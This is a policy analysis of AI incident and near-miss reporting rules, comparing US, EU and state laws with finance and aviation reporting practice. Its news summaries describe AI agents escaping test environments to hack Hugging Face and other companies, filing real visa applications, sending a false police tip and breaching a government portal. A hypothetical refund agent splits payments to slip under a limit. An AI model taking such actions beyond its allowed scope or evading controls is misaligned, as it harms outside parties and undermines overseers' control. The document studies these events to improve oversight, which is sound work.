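New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that both shorten the reporting window to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable event. The shorter deadline will not affect events outside that definition.

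These laws also leave out smaller developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo responding to New York's rules, argues for independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. According to the memo, hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, many designed for finance and business operations. If a bank's refund agent runs on a small open model, there may be no frontier developer to report an incident.

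### The Hugging Face breach

California's threshold had its first prominent test in July 2026. During an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly, but state officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, which the governor vetoed.

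OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach at all. Nobody died or was injured, critical infrastructure kept running, and they see no serious harm to property or infringement of fundamental rights. Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this breach, but warns that future cases may not be reportable.

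If specialists still disagree about a well-documented case months later, the definition won't help a developer much in the first few days. An outside company was compromised, so the breach was not a near miss. It was serious but fell below California's threshold, which suggests that a threshold designed for catastrophes will exclude more than trivial incidents.

Disclosure proved useful. Matias and Zhang write that developers quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents at other firms. One company's account apparently gave the others a reason to check their own records. This is only one episode, but it is the kind of learning that advocates of near-miss reporting hope for, and no reporting threshold prompted it.

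In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company's proposed wording covers only conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. The word "could" might bring in some near misses, but the law would still not cover an agent that makes wrong payments inside its own bank.

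### A federal definition without a harm test

The October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), comes from three US agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's preferred term.

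An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed those measures, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The action need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

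An SI control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Both definitions depend on whether the operator kept control, so the federal "near-miss" differs from a near miss in the ordinary sense. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the State Department processed none of them.

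In terms of harm, this was at most a near miss. Hoefer thinks it looks like a control incident because the model crossed from a practice environment into a live one. It would have been a near miss in the federal sense if, for instance, the model had tried to reach the real form and a filter had stopped it.

A footnote in the guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. It lists "executing unauthorized financial transactions" among the control incidents that could happen outside cybersecurity. The agencies evidently thought the definition could apply to payments, even though they wrote it mainly for AI developers.

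Actions that an attacker directs do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense for studying how agents behave unprompted, but it would be awkward for a bank. If a fraudster hides instructions in a message and tricks the agent into issuing refunds, the bank loses as much as if the agent had issued them unprompted, yet only the unprompted refunds fit the definition.

Three of the ten practices recommended in the guidance concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near-misses to the three agencies, according to Hoefer, but nobody has to use them.

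The agencies also want each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and they leave further work on scoring for later. Until there is a common scale, reports from different companies will be hard to compare. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists another unfinished task, clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. That division would determine whether a bank that buys an agent, its supplier or both should report.

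### The unfinished White House process

Reporting to the federal government may become less voluntary. In early October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Stan (2026) quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* the task force's warning that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

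A month later the process was still in development, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article that the software vendor Emergent published on its own site. The article also says the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report voluntarily. If that is right, officials had started to worry that threats would discourage the reports they wanted.

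Any reporting process will need a rule for when the deadline starts. Hoefer describes another Anthropic episode, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have shortened the delay by a few days at most, because nearly all of it came before anyone noticed the tip.

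A reporting deadline would have helped more in Australia. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, waited a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

The most detailed proposal for widening these regimes comes from GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that policymakers:

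1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours, so that developers report early and candidly;
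7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Only the first two change which events developers must report. The others would make the reports more useful, and several would also apply in finance. Better attribution and data preservation, for example, would help a bank work out whether its own settings or a supplier's update had caused a run of bad refunds.

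GovAI uses the Hugging Face breach to illustrate the weaknesses of current rules. The breach directly supports the second recommendation because it happened during an evaluation. It supports the case for reporting near misses less directly. Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months beforehand. Reports of those earlier events might have prompted someone to intervene, but only if the company had detected them and an official had recognised their importance.

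### The case against wider mandatory reporting

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that policymakers often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. A mechanism that mixes them up can be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The Forum's members would have to file the extra reports, so they have an interest in a narrow scope. The distinction is still sound, and it resembles the one between reporting to help supervisors respond and reporting to help them learn.

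Near misses would be particularly hard to define in a mandatory rule. Security evaluations test what a model will do under pressure, so a successful one may produce dozens of alarming events in an afternoon. If developers had to report every event that carried a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, some might report everything and others very little, depending on how cautious their lawyers were. Such a vague standard is a bigger problem in a law with penalties than in voluntary guidance.

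*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. California chose to collect more evidence about AI risks before legislating further. Near-miss reports would provide such evidence, so the risk of acting too early is a better argument for a pilot than for leaving the threshold unchanged.

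Another objection is that the reports might teach regulators little. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent failures at AI labs to faulty testing environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If so, near-miss reports would mostly confirm familiar advice. Thallam nevertheless suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. Familiar failures can still be worth counting if companies keep neglecting the known remedy.

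Companies have also disclosed a lot without being legally required to. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and allowed an outside investigation, and Anthropic published its own report on similar incidents. But voluntary disclosure has been uneven. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

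### The refund example under the AI rules

If the fictional bank operated in both the EU and the United States, Article 73 would cover neither the blocked batch nor variant B, because preparing refunds is not a high-risk use. SB 53 would not apply to the bank, and the agent's developer would not have to report variant B because the harm is far too small.

The federal definitions are harder to apply. On a broad reading, variant B is a control incident because nobody told the agent to prepare each refund twice, and a bank has an implicit policy against paying people twice. The footnote's reference to unauthorised transactions supports this reading. On a narrower reading, the agent did its assigned job badly. It never got around the payment limit, which failed in variant B only because a person had set it too high. The narrower reading seems more natural, since otherwise almost any large error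 by an agent would count as a loss of control.

In variant C, the agent reacts to the payment limit by splitting the refunds into batches that each fall below it. Staff notice and cancel the payments before any money leaves.

| Rule | Blocked batch | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No report: not a high-risk use | No report: not a high-risk use | No report: not a high-risk use |
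| California's SB 53 | No report | No report: harm far too small | No report, unless the behaviour also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| US federal guidance (voluntary) | Probably neither an incident nor a near-miss | Arguable, but probably an ordinary error | Control incident: the agent got around a limit |

Variant C is the clearest control incident of the three, although it costs customers nothing. Variant B may not qualify as one, even though it sends out £1.8 million in duplicate refunds. A financial supervisor that copied the federal definition would hear about agents that evade their limits but could miss agents that make expensive mistakes within them. Most near misses at a bank may be mistakes within limits, because few UK firms give their agents broad autonomy.

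## What can a supervisor infer from failures that harmed nobody?

If a supervisor adopted a definition broad enough to cover the blocked refunds, and banks reported such events, the supervisor would soon have far more near misses than serious losses to study. Near misses are good evidence of how often an AI system fails and how its failures begin, but much weaker evidence of how often those failures will end in serious harm, because that also depends on the safeguards.

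### Five years without a loss

The fictional bank has used its refund agent for five years without a serious loss. If such losses occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of five clean years is e^(−5r). By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 0.6 a year. The bank can therefore rule out only average rates above one serious loss every 20 months.

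Under the statistical rule of three, if a bank goes n years without a serious loss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the yearly rate of such losses is roughly 3/n. To show that serious losses happen less than once in 20 years, the bank would need about 60 years without one, and it would have replaced its AI agent many times by then.

Now suppose the bank also recorded 40 near misses in those five years, and that in each case the payment limit was the last safeguard. If the limit fails to stop 2% of bad batches, the estimated rate of serious losses is 40/5 × 0.02 = 0.16 a year, or about one every six years. If it fails 10% of the time, the estimate is 0.8 a year, or one every 15 months. (Strictly, the 40 are only the batches that the limit caught, so the true figures are slightly higher.)

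The count of 40 also has sampling error and is compatible with about 6 to 11 near misses a year. But the ends of that range differ by less than a factor of two, while the two failure rates differ by a factor of five. With the near-miss data, most of the uncertainty is therefore about the safeguard rather than the losses.

The near-miss log alone cannot give a tighter upper bound on serious losses than the clean record does. The limit stopped all 40 bad batches, so by the rule of three it probably fails less than 3/40 of the time, or 7.5%. Multiplying that by eight near misses a year gives 0.6, the bound the bank already had. The bounds match because the annual rate of near misses is calculated from the same 40 events, so the 40 cancels out. The log does make a 10% failure rate look unlikely, because the bank would then have expected about four losses.

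Near misses tell a supervisor more when the bank also tests the safeguard separately. The bank can send artificial bad batches to a copy of its payment system, and if the limit stops 150 out of 150, the limit probably fails less than 2% of the time. With eight near misses a year, that implies fewer than about 0.16 serious losses a year. The tests might take an afternoon, while reaching the same bound from loss records alone would take almost 19 years without a serious loss.

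These tests can mislead too, because a payment limit doesn't fail at random. It blocks every batch above a certain value and passes every batch below it. A 2% failure rate might mean that somebody sets the limit too high for about one week a year, during which it stops nothing. If the bank ran all 150 tests in a normal week, it would miss the problem. The worst case is a software release that breaks the agent and resets the limit at the same time, since the bad batch would then arrive while the limit was too high to stop it.

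### Thirty banks and one supplier

A supervisor can pool records from many banks. If 30 banks have each gone five years without a serious loss, their combined record covers 150 years, and the upper bound falls to 3/150 = 0.02 per bank per year, or one loss per bank every 50 years. The supervisor can calculate this without near-miss data, but must be confident that it would have heard about every serious loss and known whether AI was involved.

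However, the figure of 0.02 losses a year is an average per bank. The bound across all 30 banks is 0.6 losses a year, and one badly run bank could account for all of those losses.

The calculation also assumes that failures at different banks are independent. If all 30 buy the same refund agent, one faulty update can reach every bank on the same day. Their combined record is then closer to five years of experience with one supplier than to 150 independent years. For failures that start with the supplier, the bound goes back up to 0.6 a year, and each failure could hit all 30 banks. With three suppliers serving ten banks each, the bound would be 3/15 = 0.2 a year. Different suppliers may also build on the same model, so a supervisor would have to map these connections before it could trust a pooled figure.

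Shared failures also make near misses harder to count. If one update produces 30 blocked batches in an afternoon, the supervisor should count one fault at the supplier when estimating how often the agent fails. When estimating how often the banks' payment limits fail, it can count 30 trials, provided each bank set its own limits.

### Layered defences

Most banks would have more than one safeguard against a bad batch. The psychologist James Reason developed the best-known model of how such defences fail, in which each defence is like a slice of Swiss cheese. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's mistake. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that designers or managers created and that may go unnoticed for years. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice.

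The refund agent might have four layers of protection: testing before each update, an automatic check for duplicates, a staff member who samples each batch, and the payment limit. If each layer misses 10% of bad batches and the layers fail independently, one bad batch in 10,000 gets through. If the last two layers always fail together, one in 1,000 gets through.

Layers of protection can easily depend on each other. Staff who know about the payment limit may check the batches less carefully. If the bank replaces them with an AI reviewer built on the same model as the refund agent, the reviewer may overlook the agent's mistakes.

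Reason's model is easiest to apply after an accident, when investigators already know where the holes were, and it gives no method for finding the next hole. It is more useful as a guide to what a near-miss report should contain. A batch that got past three layers deserves much more attention than one that the first check rejected, even though neither caused a loss. A supervisor can tell the two apart only if the report lists which layers failed and which one held. The US nuclear regulator goes further and calculates how close each serious reactor event came to an accident.

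*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers another way to decide which harmless events matter. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, whether or not it did harm.

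The proposal concerns extreme threats, but the test could work for a refund agent. If the bank had claimed that its testing catches duplicate payments, the blocked batch would refute that claim and slightly strengthen any claim about the payment limit. However, a bank could reduce its reports by claiming very little, so somebody would have to review the claims first.

### Heinrich's ratio

Some safety managers have relied on a fixed ratio instead of asking how well safeguards work. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Later writers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the serious ones at the top.

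Applying the ratio to the fictional bank's 40 near misses gives about 0.13 serious losses over five years, or 0.03 a year. This is the same as the earlier calculation if the safeguard fails about 0.3% of the time at every firm and for every kind of failure, but nothing about the bank justifies that rate. The result is a sixth of the estimate for a limit that fails 2% of the time and a thirtieth of the estimate for one that fails 10% of the time.

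Later research undermined the idea of a universal ratio. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found 600 harmless events for each serious injury, a different ratio from Heinrich's. Critics have also been unable to find the records behind Heinrich's figures.

Minor accidents and disasters often have different causes. Preventing slips and cuts, for example, does little to prevent an explosion. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistakenly treated its improving injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

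A bank could make the same mistake by adding up all its AI errors. If a chatbot gives the wrong branch opening hours 300 times, the bank learns almost nothing about its refund agent, and fixing the chatbot would lower the total without making a large loss any less likely. The blocked batch is much better evidence because it followed the same path as variant B until the last step. Near misses therefore need to be sorted by type and potential loss before they are counted.

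### Near misses as false reassurance

People who see a near miss may also draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read a version in which the manager's decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager who failed were significantly different.

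The next experiments tested whether near misses affect later choices. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover mission and decided how much risk to take. In one experiment, both groups saw data on past failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The same odds felt less dangerous to them, though they had not necessarily concluded that failure was less likely.

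Surviving a fault can be some evidence of safety when a safeguard prevented the harm. The fictional bank has some such evidence, because its payment limit stopped all 40 bad batches. But in the near misses Dillon and Tinsley studied, chance helped to avert the failure, and past luck gives no protection against the next fault. A near-miss report should therefore make clear whether a safeguard worked as designed or chance helped to prevent the harm.

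The effect seems to extend beyond students and space missions. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found it in decisions about hurricane evacuation, cruises and oil drilling, among people with different levels of expertise. A press release on Newswise describes related studies in which professional risk experts, like the general public, took fewer precautions after a near miss.

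How people respond to a near miss can depend on whether it had conspicuous bad consequences. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane threat that had passed without damage. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than those who knew of no earlier threat. An earlier near miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect.

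The blocked batch is the first kind, since it left no damage for anyone to see. A report form could ask what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, so that the reader sees "£1.8 million" instead of "no impact". This seems worth trying, although findings from hurricane experiments may well not apply to bank staff.

Behaviour outside the laboratory is less consistent. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first missed the state, but the researchers found no sign that residents then took the second less seriously.

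Between 1990 and 2007, airlines learned from near misses only when the event belonged to a recognised category that people already linked to past accidents, according to Georgetown University's summary of research by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen. That is discouraging for AI, because new kinds of failure have no accident history. The first bank to see an agent split its payments to get under a limit might treat it as a curiosity. A supervisor that received reports of the same behaviour from three banks would have more reason to take it seriously.

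### Knight Capital

The collapse of a trading system at Knight Capital in 2012 shows how a firm can miss both an immediate warning and an older one. Knight was an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The system was conventional software, not AI, but it acted quickly and without human approval, as some AI agents now do. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what happened:

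1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once an order was complete, and it did not retest the function.
2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
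3. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff automated emails that named the order router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them.
4. After the opening, the eighth server kept sending orders that customers had not asked for. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.
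5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This reactivated Power Peg there as well and made things worse.

Knight lost more than $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges, as the SEC (2013) announced.

Knight had not designed the 97 emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, though they look like an obvious warning in hindsight. How unusual they were depends on how many similar emails arrived on an ordinary morning. Monitoring of AI systems has a comparable problem because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, people have to sort and check the alerts, and large volumes create a lot of work.

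Only Knight could have used the warning in the 89 minutes between the first email and the opening of the market, so no reporting scheme could have helped then. An earlier event was more useful to a supervisor. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes, and the firm lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

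This earlier event cost money, so it was an incident rather than a near miss. It would still have been a good reason to ask Knight what would stop a different system from sending bad orders. A supervisor that had seen it alongside similar events at other brokers might have asked that question, though it might equally have accepted the narrow fix. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. Testing the limit would have revealed this even if nobody had predicted the Power Peg fault.

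### Why the count might rise

Suppose a bank reports eight near misses involving its AI refund agent one year and sixteen the next. The agent may have become more dangerous, but it may also be handling more refunds, or the bank may have become better at noticing faults.

Suppose a bank reported eight near misses by an AI agent in one year and sixteen in the next. If the agent made one million decisions in the first year and four million in the second, the rate of reported near misses fell from eight to four per million. Better detection can also make reports rise while near misses fall. If the bank noticed a quarter of its near misses in the first year and three-quarters in the second, the true totals were about 32 and 21, a drop of about a third.

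A low number of near-miss reports can be misleading. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of its projects. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched during a period of low near-miss reporting, so anyone who judged danger by the number of reports would have been reassured just before the disaster.

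A supervisor can correct for greater use by dividing the count by some measure of activity. Each measure suits some systems better than others:

| Denominator | Suits | Can mislead when |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Credit scoring, fraud screening and other systems that make many similar judgements | The stakes vary, as between a £20 refund and a £200,000 loan |
| Transactions, by number or value | Payments, refunds and trading | One fault affects thousands of transactions at once |
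| Agent hours | Agents that work on long tasks with many steps | A new version does far more in an hour than the old one |

For the refund fault, the number of model updates may be a more useful denominator than any of these. The agent could process refunds correctly for months and then produce 12,000 bad ones after a single change. Dividing failures by transactions would make the agent look safest in a busy year with few updates, even if every update carried the same risk.

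Pooling near-miss reports across banks makes real changes easier to detect. At a bank that averages eight near misses a year, the count would have to reach 14 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Thirty such banks would average 240 a year in total, and a rise of about 11% would be enough. This assumes that the near misses are independent, so the supervisor would first have to group any that came from the same supplier's update.

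Dividing the number of reported near misses by a bank's activity does not correct for events that nobody noticed. A bank that reports two near misses may be safer than one that reports 40, or it may not be looking for them. Supervisors also cannot easily compare banks with an industry norm, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near-miss surveillance in AI.

A bank can estimate what share of an agent's errors it catches by planting some. If it secretly adds 50 harmless test errors to the agent's output and 30 of them appear in the near-miss log, it is catching about 60%. The supervisor could then scale up the bank's count of real near misses to estimate the total, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. People find it easier to invent obvious errors than subtle ones, so the 60% is probably too high.

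## How does aviation get close calls reported?

When bank staff catch an error, a financial supervisor learns of it only if somebody reports it. Aviation has been working on the same problem since the 1970s. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to an outside body. Airlines run programmes in which the regulator helps decide how to respond to a report. Flight recorders and radar pick up events that nobody reports, and European law requires people to report a list of occurrences. Together these measures produce a huge amount of information, although they did not prevent a collision over Washington in January 2025.

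### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board, according to *Boeing 727-231*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

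Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. The two flights are like the blocked refund batch and variant B, except that a payment limit stopped the refund batch, while United's crew escaped by luck.

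The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme in spring 1975 but soon decided that NASA, the US space agency, should receive the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it expected more people to report if an agency without those powers kept their names. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, run by NASA and funded by the FAA.

### What happens to a report

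NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, member of the cabin crew or anyone else sends in a report, online or by post. Some reports arrive through airlines' own programmes.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They refer crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.
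3. If the report describes a hazard that somebody should fix, the analysts send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation with the power to act.
4. They combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which records deserve full analysis. They code those using standard categories, and may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the people involved. It returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as a dated receipt, and destroys the original report.
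6. The coded record goes into a public database.

Reports are therefore confidential but not anonymous. NASA knows who wrote each one for a while, which analysts need in order to call the reporter back. Combining reports in step 4 also deals with one of the problems in counting AI incidents, since five accounts of the same event become one record.

NASA cannot order anyone to act on its alerts, many of which concern small problems. In 2023, one alert led Los Angeles airport to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather, and another led the FAA to correct charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

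The latest full-year total in the briefing is 106,087 reports, for 2023. Volume has since grown to generally more than 10,000 a month, compared with about 400 in the early days. NASA has issued roughly one alert for every 280 reports since 1976. A supervisor that copied the model would need specialists willing to read many reports that lead to no immediate action. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports, so these specialists would also be reading unverified claims.

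### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out protections for reporters. The FAA will not ask NASA for their reports, and a regulation bars it from using them in enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. The FAA says NASA has never breached reporters' confidentiality.

The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar. Here the second protection applies. The FAA can find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

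- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

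The protection is narrower than immunity. A finding of a violation stays on the pilot's record, so a pilot can expect to benefit about once every five years. "Inadvertent" also means more than "not deliberate". *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, by the law firm Shackelford, describes a case under an earlier version of the policy in which a pilot lost the protection despite not acting deliberately.

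The waiver probably encourages some reports more than others. A pilot who suspects that radar recorded a mistake has a strong reason to file within ten days. If nobody else could have noticed the mistake, the pilot gains little from the waiver and needs another motive, such as a wish to warn others.

### Reporting inside the airline

NASA removes the names from ASRS records, so nobody can use them to retrain a particular crew. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) allows this kind of follow-up. Employees of a participating airline send reports to a committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and, typically, the labour union. According to American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees*, the committee looks for causes and develops corrective action for the individual and recommendations for the airline.

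ASAP involves the regulator directly, which the FAA had avoided with ASRS. It protects employees through an agreement about what a report can lead to. FAA's *ASAP Process Procedures Manual Example* promises that staff can disclose events without fear of FAA action against their licence or discipline by their employer. ASRS makes no equivalent promise about employers. A 2018 US law strengthened the arrangement by presuming that an employee's report qualifies for the programme, according to FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*.

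### Data that does not depend on a reporter

Airlines also collect data from their planes' flight recorders and search it for signs of trouble. These flight-data programmes catch events that crews forgot, did not notice or chose not to report.

Flight recorder data are particularly useful for identifying close calls with other aircraft. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that first warns pilots about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier, required its pilots to report any alert telling them to climb or descend, but also tracked these alerts through recorder data. PSA generally did not learn about traffic conflicts from Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) reports, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the Washington accident.

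A national programme pools recorder data, ASAP reports and other records. MITRE, a non-profit contractor, removes the names and analyses the combined data. The programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

Automatically collected data has gaps too. The collision-avoidance system does not issue climb or descend instructions below 900 feet, to spare pilots false alarms near the ground. Milder warnings continue at lower heights, but about half the commercial aircraft using Washington's Reagan National Airport were not set up to record them. The pooled data was therefore weakest close to the runway. PSA also waited three to six months for its submissions to appear in the shared system.

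### Europe's list of reportable events

The EU relies more on mandatory reporting. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and certain other staff to report any event on a detailed list if it may represent a significant safety risk, even if nobody is hurt. The list includes near collisions, smoke or fire on board and aircraft entering a runway without permission. The duty to report depends largely on the type of event, rather than on the clients affected and the costs, as it does under DORA.

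An individual has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event to report it, usually to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. If the employer identifies an actual or potential safety risk when analyzing the event, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the individual's report and, in principle, final results within three months. A voluntary channel accepts reports of events that are not on the mandatory reporting list and reports from people who have no duty to file.

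The regulation protects reporters through what it calls "just culture". Front-line staff should not be punished for actions that fit their experience and training, but they can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they know about only because someone reported it. Employers may not penalise the reporter either, except for wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

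Since 2023, European authorities have also used a common scheme to classify the risk of each event. They judge how many people could have died in the most likely resulting accident, and how close the event came to that accident, given the remaining safeguards. A near collision between two full airliners scores highly even if the passengers noticed nothing. The blocked refunds would likewise be rated on how much money could have been paid out and on the single safeguard left.

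International rules reserve full investigations for a much smaller group of events. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, defines a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly probable. According to a note to the definition, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Countries must investigate serious incidents involving all but the lightest aircraft, whether or not anyone was injured. Most reported events don't meet this definition and serve mainly as data.

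### Why the number of reports is hard to interpret

Reporting to ASRS and ASAP is voluntary, so the number of reports is as ambiguous as a bank's count of near misses. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

Even the people who run these programmes have interpreted both rises and falls in reporting favourably. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* (2023). When reports fell in a programme for charter operators, Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* found encouraging signs that safety measures were working, but the foundation also planned to watch for "reporting fatigue".

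### The close calls before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided near Reagan National, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to a runway. Even a helicopter that kept to the route's 200-foot limit and stayed along the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

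The investigators then searched every system that might have contained a warning. The table shows how many close encounters between helicopters and planes near the airport each system had on record.

| Source | How an event gets in | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone chooses to report | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Controllers' voluntary programme | Controllers choose to report | 2011–2023 | 2 |
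| Controllers' mandatory reports | Controllers must report | 2013–2024 | 8 |
| ASAP | Pilots choose to report | 2020–2024 | 18 |
| Radar, within 500 feet | Automatic, for two helicopter routes | 2018–2025 | 67 |
| Radar, within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Automatic, for commercial flights | 2021–2024 | About 4,700 |

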